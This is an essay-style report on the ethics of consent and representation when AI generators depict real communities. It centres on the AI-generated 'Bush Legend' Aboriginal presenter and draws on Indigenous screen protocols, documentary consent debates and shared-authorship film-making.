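# Consent and Representation When AI Generates Depictions of Real Communities

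## What it means to generate a picture of a real community

Generative AI models produce pictures, video, voices and text on request, and a request can name a real community, such as an Aboriginal nation, blind people in Kenya, or refugees. The person who appears in the result is invented, and nobody from the community need have taken part. Photographers, film-makers and anthropologists have argued for decades about what the maker of a picture owes to the people in it, and three norms came out of that argument. The people shown should share in the making, be able to judge the result, and be able to refuse. Whether these norms also bind the companies that build AI models, or the people who type the requests, is a newer question.

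In this report, a generator is a model that makes images, video, voice or text from a request, and its deployer is whoever offers it to users and sets its rules. A depiction is anything presented as showing a community or one of its members, whether or not a real individual appears in it. A community is a set of people who share an identity and recognise one another as sharing it. Some communities have a council or elders who can decide for them, but many do not.

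### The Bush Legend case

In December 2025 a cheerful AI-generated Aboriginal man called Jarren began presenting short videos about Australian wildlife. He stands on red dirt in khaki, or with ochre on his skin, and talks over didgeridoo music about a nearby snake or crocodile, which is also AI-generated. By January 2026 his Bush Legend pages had 92,000 followers on Facebook, 89,000 on Instagram and 25,000 on TikTok, according to Te Ao Māori News' *No Mob, No Country*, and many of those followers took him for a real person.

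Keagan Mason, a content creator in Hawke's Bay, New Zealand, created Jarren. Australian reports call Mason South African, but he calls himself a New Zealander and says he has lived there for over 30 years. Guenzler (2026) reported in *Social media accounts featuring AI-generated Indigenous host slammed as 'digital Blackface'* that Mason's previous project, Nec Minnit News, used AI-generated Māori presenters to deliver made-up news. The Bush Legend pages sold subscriptions at $2.99 a month, although Jarren said in one video that he was not asking anyone for money.

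The phrase in Guenzler's headline is an established term for the online use of Black people's images and voices by people who are not Black. Here it covered several different complaints. Net FM's *Jarren is hailed the 'Indigenous Steve Irwin'* reported that Terri Janke, a Wuthathi, Yadhaigana and Meriam lawyer, said the page broke Indigenous protocols about who can speak for Country (the land, together with a people's ties and duties to it). Janke also said that Jarren took space from real rangers. Peter Lucas-Jones, who runs the Māori media company Te Hiku Media, objected to the missing relationship with Indigenous people, saying that outsiders who make Indigenous content have to engage with them. Tamika Worrell, who teaches critical Indigenous studies at Macquarie University, wrote in Live Science's *Indigenous TikTok star 'Bush Legend' is actually AI-generated* that any income should go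 to the communities whose likeness Mason had borrowed. She had also read comments that praised Jarren while denigrating all other Indigenous people, which harm real readers even though Jarren is not a real person.

*Man behind ‘digital blackface’ controversy revealed as living in NZ* (Te Ao Māori News, 2026) reports Mason's response that his characters do not represent any specific individual, culture or community, that the subject is wildlife, and that he does not speak for any cultural group. He also had Jarren tell critics on video, "If this isn't your thing – no worries – scroll and move on."

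Part of the dispute is about how the videos were labelled. Mason said he had always clearly labelled them as digitally created. The profile text did mention AI-generated visuals, and Worrell found watermarks or captions on some of the videos. But Guenzler found no AI label on Facebook or Instagram, where Meta's guidance may require one for realistic video, and the National Indigenous Times confirmed that filters on the pages deleted comments that mentioned AI. These accounts can all be true, since someone scrolling past would probably miss a notice in the profile text. The comment filters, however, are hard to reconcile with a wish to inform viewers.

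Even a perfect label would not settle the rest of the dispute. Worrell asked why, if the videos are only about animals, Mason insisted on the likeness of an Aboriginal man. Mason holds that a character who isn't any particular person doesn't represent anyone. His critics think that a figure can depict Aboriginal people without depicting a particular Aboriginal person, and that people can still be wronged by it.

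### How a generator produces a person nobody photographed

An image generator learns from pictures paired with captions. During training, software mixes random noise into a picture, and a neural network uses the noisy version and the caption to estimate the direction back to the original. The software then slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. After hundreds of millions of pictures, those numbers encode which shapes, colours and faces tend to go with which words. To answer a request, the software starts from pure noise and applies the network's estimates step by step, using the words of the request in place of the caption. The result is usually a new picture that fits the learned patterns, not a copy of an old one.

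An image generator asked for an Aboriginal man in the outback returns what was typical of those words in its training pictures. The effect is easy to see with places. Hellmann's *Historical images made with AI recycle colonial stereotypes and bias* found that Sora, OpenAI's video generator, renders New Zealand before colonisation as empty wilderness, which is how European settlers liked to picture it.

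A rule about depictions could apply at five points in this process: the training data, the later tuning, the handling of requests, the filtering of outputs, and publication or sale.

*Mage-Flow* (Microsoft Mage Team, 2026) describes an image generator whose training data was filtered from roughly 10 billion image–text pairs to about 1.3 billion. The filters test for size, blur, brightness, watermarks, sexual content and visual appeal, but not for who is in a picture or whether that person consented. They also remove near-monochrome pictures, which presumably excludes most archive portraits. Another AI model then wrote new captions for the remaining pictures. *Lens* (2026) describes a second generator trained on about 800 million images that were also recaptioned by a model, all in English. An AI model therefore often chooses the words that link a face to a community, and the person in the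 photograph has no say in them.

A rule could require consent before material enters a training set. The Aboriginal publisher Magabala Books has asked the UN Special Rapporteur on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples for guardrails of this kind. In *Verbal Submission*, its chief executive, Brown, reported that Meta had taken more than 37 Magabala titles to train AI without the creators' consent, and that Australian copyright law gives those creators no recourse. Her case concerns books, but pictures enter training sets in much the same way.

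After a generator's first training, developers tune it towards the kinds of picture they prefer. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that thousands of valid images can satisfy the same prompt, so somebody has to choose among them. For *Mage-Flow*, the developers wrote about 20,000 prompts and used automatic graders to score the results on lettering, looks and fidelity to the prompt. The method needs only a score, so a community could score pictures of itself. *Beyond Bias* (2026) goes further and proposes that artists and cultural practitioners co-create the datasets and the tuning.

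A deployer can check a request before it reaches the generator. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a language model that compares each request with company policy and refuses those that violate it.

**Filtering of outputs.** Another model checks the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI tested its full set of safeguards with prompts written to provoke forbidden images. With one of its two new models, 77.0% of the prompts ended in a harmless picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced a forbidden picture that would have reached the user. Those rates are good for rules that a company has already written down. The policy categories in the test range from sexual content and hate to political material and religious figures, and a picture of a dignified, invented Aboriginal ranger seems to fall under none of them. The safeguards can block a picture,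 but they do not yet check whether it goes against a community's wishes.

Both checks also depend on the deployer running the service. Microsoft has published the Mage-Flow models for anyone to download, and they are small enough to run on a desktop computer, where the user decides which checks to keep.

**Publication or sale.** Platforms, shops and publishers control the last point. OpenAI attaches provenance data and an invisible watermark to its images so that others can trace where a picture came from. Meta can require a label. A marketplace can refuse a picture or accept it. In 2025 the National Indigenous Times reported that Adobe's stock photo platform was distributing images of AI-generated "Aboriginal" people.

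### Why anthropologists and film-makers met the problem first

Visual anthropology studies how people make and use pictures, and uses photographs and film in its own work. Documentary ethics is the debate among film-makers and critics about what film-makers owe the people they film, who seldom control the edit and have to live with the result. Both fields faced problems of consent and representation early because their ordinary work was to show pictures of one community to an audience in another.

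Anthropology and photography developed together in the mid-nineteenth century, as Luvaas (2022) recounts in *Photography*. Before anthropologists did fieldwork, they relied on photographs from explorers and missionaries. In the worst cases, the makers of racial studies forced colonised people to stand naked before a measuring grid. The later norms are largely a reaction to such pictures.

Individual consent is one identifiable person's agreement to be depicted for a particular purpose. Since 2016 the artist Peter Drew has put up posters across Australia that combine archival portraits, mostly of non-white people, with the word "Aussie". Most of the sitters were private people who had supplied their photographs for government identification. Marshall Wong argues in *An unconsenting medium* (2026) that they could not have anticipated this public use and, being dead, cannot refuse it.

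Community consent is agreement given for a group through a process that the group accepts. By Marshall Wong's account, Drew's posters lack this too, because he did not consult the families beforehand and communities had no meaningful say in how the posters circulated and sold. Marshall Wong considers even such permission an imperfect safeguard, because relatives cannot consent on behalf of the dead.

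Shared authorship means that the people depicted help decide what is made, how, and what happens to it afterwards. One example is the Australian television series *Bush Mechanics* (2001), a comedy about keeping old cars running in the desert. The Warlpiri Media Association produced it, Francis Jupurrurla Kelly directed it with David Batty, and Warlpiri men from the town of Yuendumu appeared in it. It differs from Bush Legend in who decided what went into it, though a viewer abroad might group the two together because of the red dirt, jokes and bush knowledge.

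Community review means that members or representatives judge a depiction before or after its release, with some power over the outcome. In the 1950s the French film-maker Jean Rouch showed his film of a hippopotamus hunt on the Niger river to the hunters. They objected to the hunting music he had added, because a hippopotamus would hear it and escape. Rouch accepted the criticism.

The right to refuse depiction is a community's claim that some or all depictions of it should not be made or shown. The anthropologist Heike Behrend, whose work Luvaas summarises, found that many Kenyan Muslims avoid photographs altogether, or appear in them only veiled or altered. The state had required women to unveil for identity photographs, and staying out of pictures became a political act, which Behrend calls "the aesthetics of withdrawal". In this case, each person can refuse by avoiding the camera, without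 a vote or a council.

### What changes when there is no camera

Each of these norms applies to a moment in the making of a photograph or film: the request to take it, the shoot, or the first screening. Jarren could be made without any of them. There was no camera, no meeting, and no sitter who could have refused. Even colonial photography could involve its subjects more than this. The historian Jane Lydon, whom Luvaas quotes, found that Aboriginal people in archival photographs had helped to shape those pictures through a "dynamic and performative relationship" with the photographer. Jarren could not shape his own depiction, and when the character responded to criticism, it was on Mason's behalf.

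Individual consent therefore barely applies unless a generated face resembles a real person. Corey Tutt, the Kamilaroi founder of the science charity DeadlyScience, raised a worry about images that resemble people who have died. In other cases only a group's norms remain, and those were always harder to apply.

One thing AI generation adds is volume. The fastest version of *Mage-Flow* makes a large image in 0.59 seconds on a single graphics processor, or about 6,000 an hour. People already made huge numbers of pictures, and Luvaas repeats an estimate that Americans take more photographs every two minutes than were taken in the whole nineteenth century. But a photograph of a person still requires someone in front of the camera. Rouch could carry one film back to one village, but nobody can take 6,000 images an hour back to the communities they depict.

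Users can be hard to find, too. Journalists identified Mason, but he is one of many creators. AAP FactCheck's *The AI avatars rallying Australians to their cause* examined accounts on which invented young Australians, some in military gear, campaign against immigration, and RMIT's *The Repost #10* (2026) covers a network of Facebook accounts run from abroad that feed AI-generated images into Australian politics. An anthropologist has a name, a university and usually a reason to go back, whereas the user of a generator may have none of these and needs no fieldwork. Nineteenth-century scholars also worked without fieldwork when they described people they had never met from pictures that others had collected.

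People who accept all of this still disagree about what follows from it. Some hold that nobody should photograph a community or generate pictures of it without its permission, and that Indigenous cultural protocols already show how to ask. Others think permission is not enough and that the community should help make the depictions. A stronger claim is that a community may refuse to be depicted at all, even accurately and kindly. The opposing view is that an invented person is nobody's likeness, so a maker needs no permission as long as the picture deceives no one. Mason makes roughly this defence, as do charities that use generated images to keep real people out of their appeals.

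## The view that a community's permission is required

On this view a community has authority over its own depiction, and an outsider who wants to depict it has to ask. The argument begins with people who are not in the picture. If a television drama teaches its viewers that Aboriginal people don't work, an Aboriginal job applicant may pay for it without ever having met the producer. Invented characters can do this as well as real ones. Janke, in *Pathways & Protocols*, a guide that she wrote in 2009 for Australia's national film agency, holds that even totally fictitious characters can affect an Indigenous community. (This is the Terri Janke who criticised Bush Legend.)

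On this view, communities hold some images, designs and stories in common. The Wandjina, an ancestral spirit that people in the Kimberley region of north-western Australia paint, represents three clan groups. No painter owns it the way a novelist owns a novel. Australian lawyers call claims over such things Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property, or ICIP. Janke defines ICIP as the objects, sites, knowledge, stories and images that a group passes from generation to generation and regards as its own. Her list of ICIP rights includes the right to authorise or refuse commercial use and the right to be recognised as "the primary guardians and interpreters of their cultures". Copyright covers little of this, because it protects individual authors for a limited time.

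On this view, a person can give permission only for what belongs to them. The Aboriginal director Erica Glynn wanted to open *My Bed Your Bed* (1998), a short fictional film about a promised marriage, with two minutes of traditional dance. The dance came from her own community, but she still asked senior people for permission. They liked the story, talked it over with others, and told her they couldn't consent at that time. Glynn then went to another community, which had experience performing for tourists, and its elders agreed. If Glynn needed permission to use her own community's dance, an outsider surely needs it too.

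These steps do not support the conclusion equally. Affecting other people rarely gives them a veto. A novel about bankers may lower the standing of every banker, but nobody thinks the novelist needs their permission. Common ownership does give a group something it can refuse to share, but only where a picture contains a shared design, dance or story. If a picture shows only an invented man with an Aboriginal face, the argument needs another premise, usually that a people whom outsiders have depicted for generations, often harmfully, has a right to decide such matters for itself.

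### From the release form to the written protocol

Film-makers started with a much weaker norm. Documentary participants normally sign a release, a form that lets the producer use the footage. Daily Maverick (2023) points out that releases protect the film-maker, the production company and the distributor, whereas informed consent is a discussion that continues throughout the project. Signing can also have consequences well beyond the original production. Margie Ratliff appeared in *The Staircase*, a documentary series about the murder trial of the man who had raised her. According to Rough Cut's *The Ethics of Exposure* (2024), two sequels followed, and then an HBO drama in which Sophie Turner played her.

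In *Whose Life Is It Anyway?* (1996), the American film scholar Pryluck looked back on *Ultimately We Are All Outsiders*, his earlier essay attacking documentary consent. The 1976 essay took its standard from medical and social research, where consent is valid only if the person gives it free of pressure and deception, knows what effects to expect, and is competent to decide. Documentary rarely meets this standard, because the film-maker picks the moment, arrives with the equipment, and can only guess how the finished scene will affect the person in it.

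By 1996 Pryluck had come to see consent as a negotiation in which power matters. One prominent director told him that he asked for written consent only after showing people the completed film. When Pryluck asked what happened if they refused, the director replied, with a sly grin, that he got the signature one way or another. Some participants can bargain by threatening to withdraw all their scenes unless the film-maker cuts one. Others lack what Pryluck, borrowing from the anthropologist Jay Ruby, calls the capacity to say no.

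Many of the men in *Titicut Follies* (1967) plainly lacked the capacity to consent. Frederick Wiseman filmed them at Bridgewater, a Massachusetts state institution for the criminally insane, and recorded guards taunting a naked inmate and a doctor force-feeding another. Wiseman had the superintendent's permission, and argued that the superintendent could consent for inmates who were not competent to do so. Massachusetts sued, arguing that the film invaded the inmates' privacy and that Wiseman had broken an agreement giving the state a say over the result. In 1969 the state's highest court restricted the film to professional audiences such as doctors and lawyers, and the public could not see it until a judge lifted the restriction in 1991. Each side claimed to protect men whom hardly anybody had asked, and the state had its own reasons for wanting the film out of sight. Any norm that lets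 one party consent for others carries the risk that the party will not consult them or will put its own interests first.

In Australia, the argument moved from individuals to groups. *The changing photographic contract* (Peterson, 2003), by an anthropologist, traces the terms on which photographers have pictured Aboriginal people since the 1840s, with turning points in the 1920s and in 1971. According to a Taipei Times (2003) review of the book that contains the chapter, Peterson documents a growing awareness of Aboriginal taboos about images, which Aboriginal people sometimes reinforced in court. In 1976, for instance, Pitjantjatjara men won an injunction in the Northern Territory against a book in which the anthropologist Charles Mountford had printed secret material. Leonardo, a journal of art and science, praised Peterson's even-handed treatment of how hard it is to reconcile the Aboriginal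 right to protect a heritage with anthropologists' wish to record it.

Another chapter in the same book, by the historian Roslyn Poignant, describes something close to what AI generators now do. Poignant recounts how nine Aboriginal people were kidnapped and toured as sideshow attractions in the 1880s. She also condemns *The Sunday Times* of London for illustrating a 1998 report on the Aboriginal community of Palm Island with a nineteenth-century picture that had been manipulated to make its subject look more "savage".

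Communities and broadcasters meanwhile wrote down their terms. In 1987 the Northern Land Council, which represents Aboriginal landowners, produced *Guess Who's Coming to Dinner in Arnhem Land*, a protocol for film crews coming onto Aboriginal land. The broadcaster SBS published another protocol, by Lester Bostock, in 1990. *Valuing Art, Respecting Culture* (Mellor and Janke, 2001) set out protocols for visual arts and craft, and Janke's film guide followed in 2009. The idea has since spread to Canada, where the Indigenous film organisation imagineNATIVE published a guide called *On-Screen Protocols & Pathways*. Arts BC, an arts body in British Columbia, lists Janke's work among the guide's inspirations.

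### What the protocols ask of a production

Janke wants film-makers to ask themselves a question from the director Darlene Johnson before anyone writes a script: "Am I the best person to tell this story?" The next step is to work out whose permission they need. Australia has over 770 Indigenous groups, according to Trove's *Behind the lens* (2020), and a film set in Yirrkala needs the agreement of people from Yirrkala. Janke warns that support from a few members does not mean the whole community supports the project.

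The producers then explain, in plain English or through an interpreter, what the film is about, who will see it, what they will pay, and whether people can review the material before broadcast. One film-maker told Janke that consultation may take six months or two years.

How much agreement a production needs depends on what it uses:

| What the production involves | What Janke asks for |
|---|---|
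| Filming Indigenous people, entering Aboriginal land, using copyright works | Consent, as a legal requirement |
| A documentary about a particular person, group or tradition; a drama with real events, identifiable people, or identifiable traditions, songs and stories | Written consent, as a strong recommendation |
| Other Indigenous characters or content, where the context is minimal or general | Consultation, without specific consent |

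Protocols are not legally binding unless a contract incorporates them, but a funder can make following them a condition of funding. In *Consultation and consent explained*, Screen Australia, the national film agency, requires written confirmation that both the people in a project and their community are willing to take part. Even a project that deals with Indigenous culture only in general terms needs a written account of the research so far and a concrete consultation plan. The agency's contracts also require producers to get a licence from the holders of any Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property (ICIP) they put in a film.

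A community's consent is still needed once filming begins. The drama series *Remote Area Nurse* needed an island in the Torres Strait for more than three months. Some council chairmen turned the producers down because filming would disrupt island life, but the chairman of Masig agreed. Masig Islanders then objected to a burial scene in their cemetery because digging a grave and leaving it empty was very bad spirit. A senior man offered his land on an uninhabited island nearby, and the crew filmed it there.

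Janke says film-makers should, at a minimum, show communities a rough cut during editing and give them at least seven days to comment. Blackfella Films, which made the history series *First Australians* (2008), left time in its schedule for this. Most groups responded well, but one disliked what it saw and broke off contact, and the film-makers needed time to reconnect with it.

The terms also cover later use of the images. A giant Wandjina appeared at the opening of the 2000 Sydney Olympics under a written agreement. The traditional owners allowed the broadcast, but anyone else who wanted the footage for another purpose needed their consent as well as the Olympic Committee's. The makers of *Uluru – An Anangu Story* (1986) agreed not to sell the material as stock footage without the Mutitjulu community's permission. The community has received about $34,000 of the film's $167,000 gross.

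All of this assumes a production that is slow, has a budget and knows where it is filming. But it also shows that asking a community for permission is possible, and most of the film-makers Janke spoke to said that consultation had enriched their projects.

### Why a group's wishes should count

Protocols record what communities ask for. Philosophers ask why an outsider should comply when no law requires it and nobody can prove any harm. Nguyen and Strohl, in *Cultural Appropriation and the Intimacy of Groups*, start from the fact that some requests, such as "Please don't touch me," give others reason to comply even without an explanation. If the speaker adds that touch gives them hives, the listener can dispute the hives, but the request alone gives the listener nothing to dispute. Nguyen and Strohl call such requests expressive and think many requests from communities are of this kind.

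On their account, these requests get their force from intimacy. Nguyen gives the example of his own marriage, in which he and his spouse use private nicknames and cheer each other up with a silly dance. Whether their friends may use the names depends only on what the couple decide, and the friends should go along with that decision. Large groups have something comparable in the hairstyles, music, dress and rites through which members express that they belong together. The members needn't know one another, because sharing the practice gives them a say over who else may take it up.

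Nguyen and Strohl limit this to distinctive practices, so the couple would have no say over their dance if it were the Electric Slide. Nguyen and Strohl also allow that other considerations can outweigh the reason. A tourist who takes Communion against the priest's request does wrong, but a comedian may be justified in making fun of the rite. They add that the reason is stronger when a group is oppressed, because self-determination matters more to people who have had little of it.

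They discuss the borrowing of styles. In a footnote, they treat taking another group as one's subject matter as a distinct phenomenon, for which their account would be a promising starting point. The account extends well to depictions of ceremonial paint or a sacred dance, but less well to faces, because having Aboriginal features is not a practice that people take part in. A generated picture of an invented Aboriginal accountant at her desk would not breach any intimacy the theory describes.

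The norm of free, prior and informed consent, found in the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, also supports this view. The General Assembly adopted the declaration in 2007. "Free" means that nobody pressures the community, "prior" that the request comes before the decision, "informed" that the community knows the purpose and likely effects, and "consent" that it can say no. Several articles direct states to seek such consent, for example before they approve a project on Indigenous land. Article 11 calls on states to provide redress for cultural, intellectual, religious and spiritual property that others took without such consent, and article 31 recognises Indigenous peoples' right to control their cultural heritage.

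The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples is not a binding treaty, and none of its articles requires consent before depicting an Indigenous person. People who think a community's permission is required argue from the Declaration's principle that a people should decide about its own land and heritage. They see no good reason to let outsiders decide how that people is publicly depicted.

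### Culture as property, and the willing member

Critics object that this view treats a culture as if it had an owner and fixed boundaries. Gutmann (2026) argues that complaints about cultural appropriation necessarily presuppose that groups collectively own their cultural products, and that whether cultural elements belong to one culture is an open question. Styles and stories have always moved between peoples, and a rule that sorts them by owner could hold each people to the way an anthropologist last described it.

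The criticism that the protocols treat culture as fixed does not really fit them. Janke describes ICIP as a living heritage that includes things people will create in the future, and her examples include a traditional dance about aeroplanes and communal songs sung in English with a guitar. She also says a new story about an Aboriginal disco dancer may need no special consent from a community.

Ownership is harder to disclaim, since the word "property" is in the name, and defenders disagree about it. Nguyen and Strohl drop ownership altogether and say that a group cannot own a hairstyle. Carnegy-Arbuthnott rejects their intimacy account and defends group ownership, but only against a background of oppression and with heavy constraints where members disagree. Dodd (2021), in *Style Appropriation, Intimacy, and Expressiveness*, accepts that group intimacy can give outsiders reasons but denies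 that a group's settled belief about whether its intimacy has been breached is always right. If Dodd is correct, an outsider may sometimes question a refusal, which makes the permission view less simple.

A second objection is that requiring a community's permission can override members who want to take part. If an Aboriginal actor wants a role and a council says no, the council's decision disadvantages someone it claims to protect.

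For this reason, Nguyen and Strohl reject automatic deference to whoever complains. They give the example of a 2015 exhibit at Boston's Museum of Fine Arts that let visitors try on kimonos in front of a Monet painting. The Japanese broadcaster NHK had commissioned the kimonos and cooperated in the show. A small, multi-ethnic group of protesters called it appropriation, while Japanese counter-protesters in kimonos defended it. The museum stopped the trying-on, in effect letting the people with the most restrictive view overrule everyone else.

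Nguyen and Strohl propose a looser test for groups that have no means of making decisions. Outsiders should treat such a group as having decided when a considerable number of members say the same thing and dissent is insignificant. When a group doesn't meet this test, Nguyen and Strohl think its wishes are unsettled. They distrust any default rule, because requiring unanimous permission would stop outsiders from doing anything and requiring a unanimous objection would let them do whatever they like.

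Janke would have to reply that the group overrules a member only over what its members hold in common. Glynn lost the use of a dance, but she still made her film. Community consent can also protect a member who is willing to take part. The actors' union told Janke of a case in the early 1990s in which a performance without proper consent put an Indigenous performer at risk of physical punishment under community law. If a production gets the community's agreement first, an employee does not have to choose between keeping the job and respecting the elders' wishes.

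This reply covers most of the protocols but not all. Janke advises film-makers to leave out sensitive personal material when family or clan representatives strongly object. Some of that material will belong to a person who wanted it told. Film-makers have not treated every objection as a veto. Darren Dale, executive producer of *First Australians*, said that consensus was not always possible. His team listened to people and told them that the series was the team's own interpretation.

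### Generated figures

Okely's *The problem with AI generated images*, written for the Arts Law Centre of Australia, summarises how Janke's firm says AI could harm ICIP rights. AI can fail to credit the holders of traditional knowledge, create misleading representations, and disregard rules about who may share a story or use a style. It can also take ICIP without consultation or consent, and the resulting material leaves that ICIP unprotected.

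Okely applies this to the "Indigenous Australians" on Adobe's stock site. Some of the figures wear meaningless body markings, whereas real markings belong to particular language groups and follow strict rules. Adobe replied that its stock images reflect their contributors' creative vision and "should not be interpreted as factual". That reply addresses accuracy, but not Okely's question about who gave permission.

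The director Rachel Perkins told Janke that many films about Indigenous people mix the cultures of several nations, and that Aboriginal audiences immediately notice the wrong names and dances. She compared these errors to a plastic bag appearing in an English period film. An image generator trained on pictures of hundreds of peoples that share one caption routinely produces the same kind of mixture.

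Under a policy that Janke reproduces for Ian Dunlop's ethnographic films, any new use of the footage needs the approval of the community shown in it, and nobody may use it as stock footage. By that standard, training an AI generator on the films would be a new use and would need new approval.

Bush Legend is a less straightforward case than its critics' anger suggests. Jarren is an invented character and tells no real person's story, so under Janke's 2009 categories his face alone would call for consultation but not consent. Consent could be needed for the ochre on his skin and the didgeridoo music if they belong to an identifiable tradition. Because he is the lead, Janke would also advise hiring Indigenous writers or directors. According to published accounts, Mason did none of these things.

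Tamika Worrell goes further than the guide, counting Jarren's likeness itself as something borrowed from communities. Reconciliation SA, a South Australian reconciliation body, gives a reason that does not depend on heritage: a fabricated Aboriginal presenter takes up space that could support real ones, who already have less access to money, equipment and networks. This harm is plausible, though nobody has measured it. It is also a reason to limit imitators whether or not a community has given permission.

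Jarren came from no particular nation, which raises the question of whom Mason should have asked. Those who think permission is required do not accept the lack of a nation as an excuse. Janke criticises film-makers who write the story first and then look for customs and sacred sites to put into it. She wants them to begin with a community and a place and let the cultural themes come from there.

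## The view that depictions should be made with the community

Janke's advice to begin with a community and a place already goes further than asking permission. Supporters of shared authorship go further still, holding that a community's share in making a depiction matters more than its signed consent. By the time a maker asks for a signature, the maker has usually chosen the subject, the style and the audience. The community can then only accept the plan, refuse it or ask for cuts, and it may well agree to a picture that it would never have made.

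In *Povos indígenas e a (co)criação artificial* (2024), Alex Potiguara, an Indigenous researcher in Brazil, retells how TV Globo journalists filmed a funeral ritual of the Bororo people and showed it on a Sunday-night programme, including parts that Bororo women must not see. In 2009 Paulinho Ecerae Kadojeba, who is Bororo, released his own video of the ritual without those parts. He knew what to leave out without consulting a protocol, whereas a permission form would have helped TV Globo only if someone had thought to ask whether any parts were restricted.

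Supporters of making depictions with the community argue that its members know what their own lives look like and have to live with the picture afterwards. This applies to a generated image of an Aboriginal accountant at her desk as much as to one of a sacred dance. The argument does not depend on the community owning its culture, an assumption that causes problems for the permission view.

### Rouch's shared anthropology

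Jean Rouch developed the best-known version of this idea, and he showed his film of a hippopotamus hunt to the hunters in it. He went to Niger in 1941 as a road engineer for the French colonial government and, according to Senses of Cinema, oversaw ten thousand forced labourers. He later became an ethnographer and made well over a hundred films.

In *The Camera and Man*, Rouch (1974) wrote that an ethnographer should spend a long time with people before filming them. He strongly opposed film crews, preferring to do the camera work himself and wanting the sound recordist to come from the group in the film. He considered it indispensable to show the rough cut, from beginning to end, to the people in it. A thesis went to a committee of examiners, but he could take a film back to the village for the people there to judge.

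Rouch became wary of film music after the hippopotamus hunters' complaint, and the same screening led to his next films. His friend Damouré Zika, who had become a local star after appearing on screen with a baby hippopotamus, suggested a feature about three young migrants, with himself as one of them. This became *Jaguar*, and the three actors later improvised its commentary. Another suggestion led to *The Lion Hunters*, which Rouch filmed between 1958 and 1965. Each time he returned, he showed the hunters his footage so far and considered their suggestions.

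Rouch and some of his colleagues called this "shared anthropology". His translator, Steven Feld, notes that the French word has the stronger sense of dividing something into equal halves. Rouch did not share the work equally. He held the camera, and when people asked for whom he made his films, his first answer was "for me". The screenings also helped his research. He went through *Horendi*, a film about the initiation of possession dancers, on a small viewer with his informants, and learned more in two weeks than he could have in three months of observation and interviews. But the people he filmed wanted the films too. Dogon villagers in Mali watched his film of their ceremony and asked for more, and he was working on a series. He expected the camera to pass eventually to the people who had always stood in front of it.

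### *Les maîtres fous*

*Les maîtres fous* ("The Mad Masters", 1955) is a hard case for this method. It shows members of the Hauka, a possession cult among migrants from Niger who worked in Accra, in what is now Ghana. They do menial jobs during the week, and at the weekend they go into a trance and are possessed by the spirits of colonial masters. The ritual is violent, and many viewers find it disturbing.

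Almost everyone rejected the film at first, according to Senses of Cinema. African intellectuals thought it perpetuated racist exoticism, while Rouch's mentor Marcel Griaule and many other Europeans objected to colonial subjects mimicking their rulers. Friends urged Rouch to destroy it. As Feld recounts in his introduction to Rouch's *Ciné-Ethnography* (2003), Rouch refused because the participants had asked him to make it. Critics now widely regard it as a classic about how Africans saw the colonial world.

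By Rouch's own standard this was a good answer. But an African student in Paris could lose standing because of the film without having had any say in it, and the Hauka could not agree to that on the student's behalf. In practice, people who make a depiction with a community work with a few of its members, and the result affects the rest. The film's later reputation does not settle the matter, because the critics in 1955 were worried about audiences at the time.

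The Senegalese novelist and film-maker Ousmane Sembène accused Rouch of looking at Africans as if they were insects. The charge does not imply that Rouch was cruel, since an entomologist can be patient with insects and even fond of them. Rouch took it seriously enough to use the same image in his 1974 essay, where he wrote that an anthropologist who shows people the films about them stops being "a sort of entomologist".

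Sembène made an exception for *Moi, un noir* (1958), set among migrants in a poor quarter of Abidjan. Oumarou Ganda, a migrant labourer who later became a film-maker, played a version of himself and improvised the narration while watching a rough cut. In remarks that appear in Sabzian's *Moi, un noir*, Sembène praised the film and said that an African could in principle have made it. His own career was an attempt to make that happen, since he wanted African directors more than he wanted European directors to listen better. *Le cinéma de Sembène Ousmane, une (double) contre-ethnographie* (Jonassaint, 2010) interprets his films as opposing the kind of ethnographic film that Rouch stood for.

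### Handing over the camera

In the summer of 1966 the film-maker Sol Worth and the anthropologist John Adair went to Pine Springs, a Navajo community in Arizona, gave cameras to a small group of residents and taught them to shoot silent 16 mm film. One student, Susie Benally, then taught her mother, Alta Kahn. Worth and Adair explained how to work the camera, measure the light and splice the film, but tried not to say what a film should be about or how its shots should fit together.

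Worth and Adair reported the results in their book *Through Navajo Eyes* (1972). The students put much more walking into their films than their teachers expected, and they mostly avoided close-ups of faces. Benally's film about weaving spends most of its time on the preparation of the wool and dyes, and much less on the finished rug. Worth and Adair connected these choices to Navajo storytelling and manners. A few beginners working near two teachers are weak evidence for how a whole people sees, and some of these choices may be ones any beginner would make. Still, an outside crew would probably have started with the weaving itself.

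The students chose their subjects, but Worth and Adair had chosen the research question, which was whether people with a different language and culture would also put films together differently. One elder, Sam Yazzie, saw this problem before the filming started. He asked whether making movies would do the sheep any harm, and Worth said no. He asked whether it would do them any good, and Worth admitted that, as far as he knew, it wouldn't. Yazzie then asked why they should make movies.

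In a 1991 essay, the anthropologist Jay Ruby sorted such arrangements by who speaks. A film-maker who speaks for people acts as their representative, often without having been appointed. Speaking with people means sharing decisions with them, including those about editing. A film-maker who speaks alongside people offers a separate view without claiming to represent them. Ruby was sceptical of films that merely let their subjects talk, because the director still chooses which parts of an interview to keep.

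Jarren, the Bush Legend presenter, fits none of these descriptions. He speaks *as* an Aboriginal man, and Mason controls what he says.

### Generating pictures with Indigenous artists

AIAI (Artificial Intelligence, Art and Indigeneity) is an attempt to apply shared authorship to Midjourney, a commercial image generator. Researchers from the University of Leeds and Dublin City University started it in 2023 with Thydêwá, a Brazilian Indigenous arts organisation. They invited 17 or 18 Indigenous artists, writers and community leaders from Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile and Peru. In online sessions, the group wrote prompts and discussed the resulting pictures.

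The organisers suggested asking for pictures of Indigenous peoples fifty years from now. The pictures looked futuristic, but the people in them had the features that colonial chroniclers had described, and nobody had a mobile phone. Some artists wondered whether phones would look different by then. Mariela Tulián pointed out that the Indigenous children were always serious, whereas the white children smiled. The artists also asked whether a picture from Midjourney could have a soul, a worry that better training data would not remove. According to Potiguara, an Indigenous artisan who makes a necklace for someone gives it life by going into the forest and picking the seeds with that person in mind.

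The team titled its preliminary slides *'These Aren't My Relatives!'*. Some of the prompts on them encouraged clichés. One asked for "mud hut, survival, farming", which was partly responsible for the cliché Midjourney produced. But other prompts consisted only of a people's name, such as Tikuna or Kaingang.

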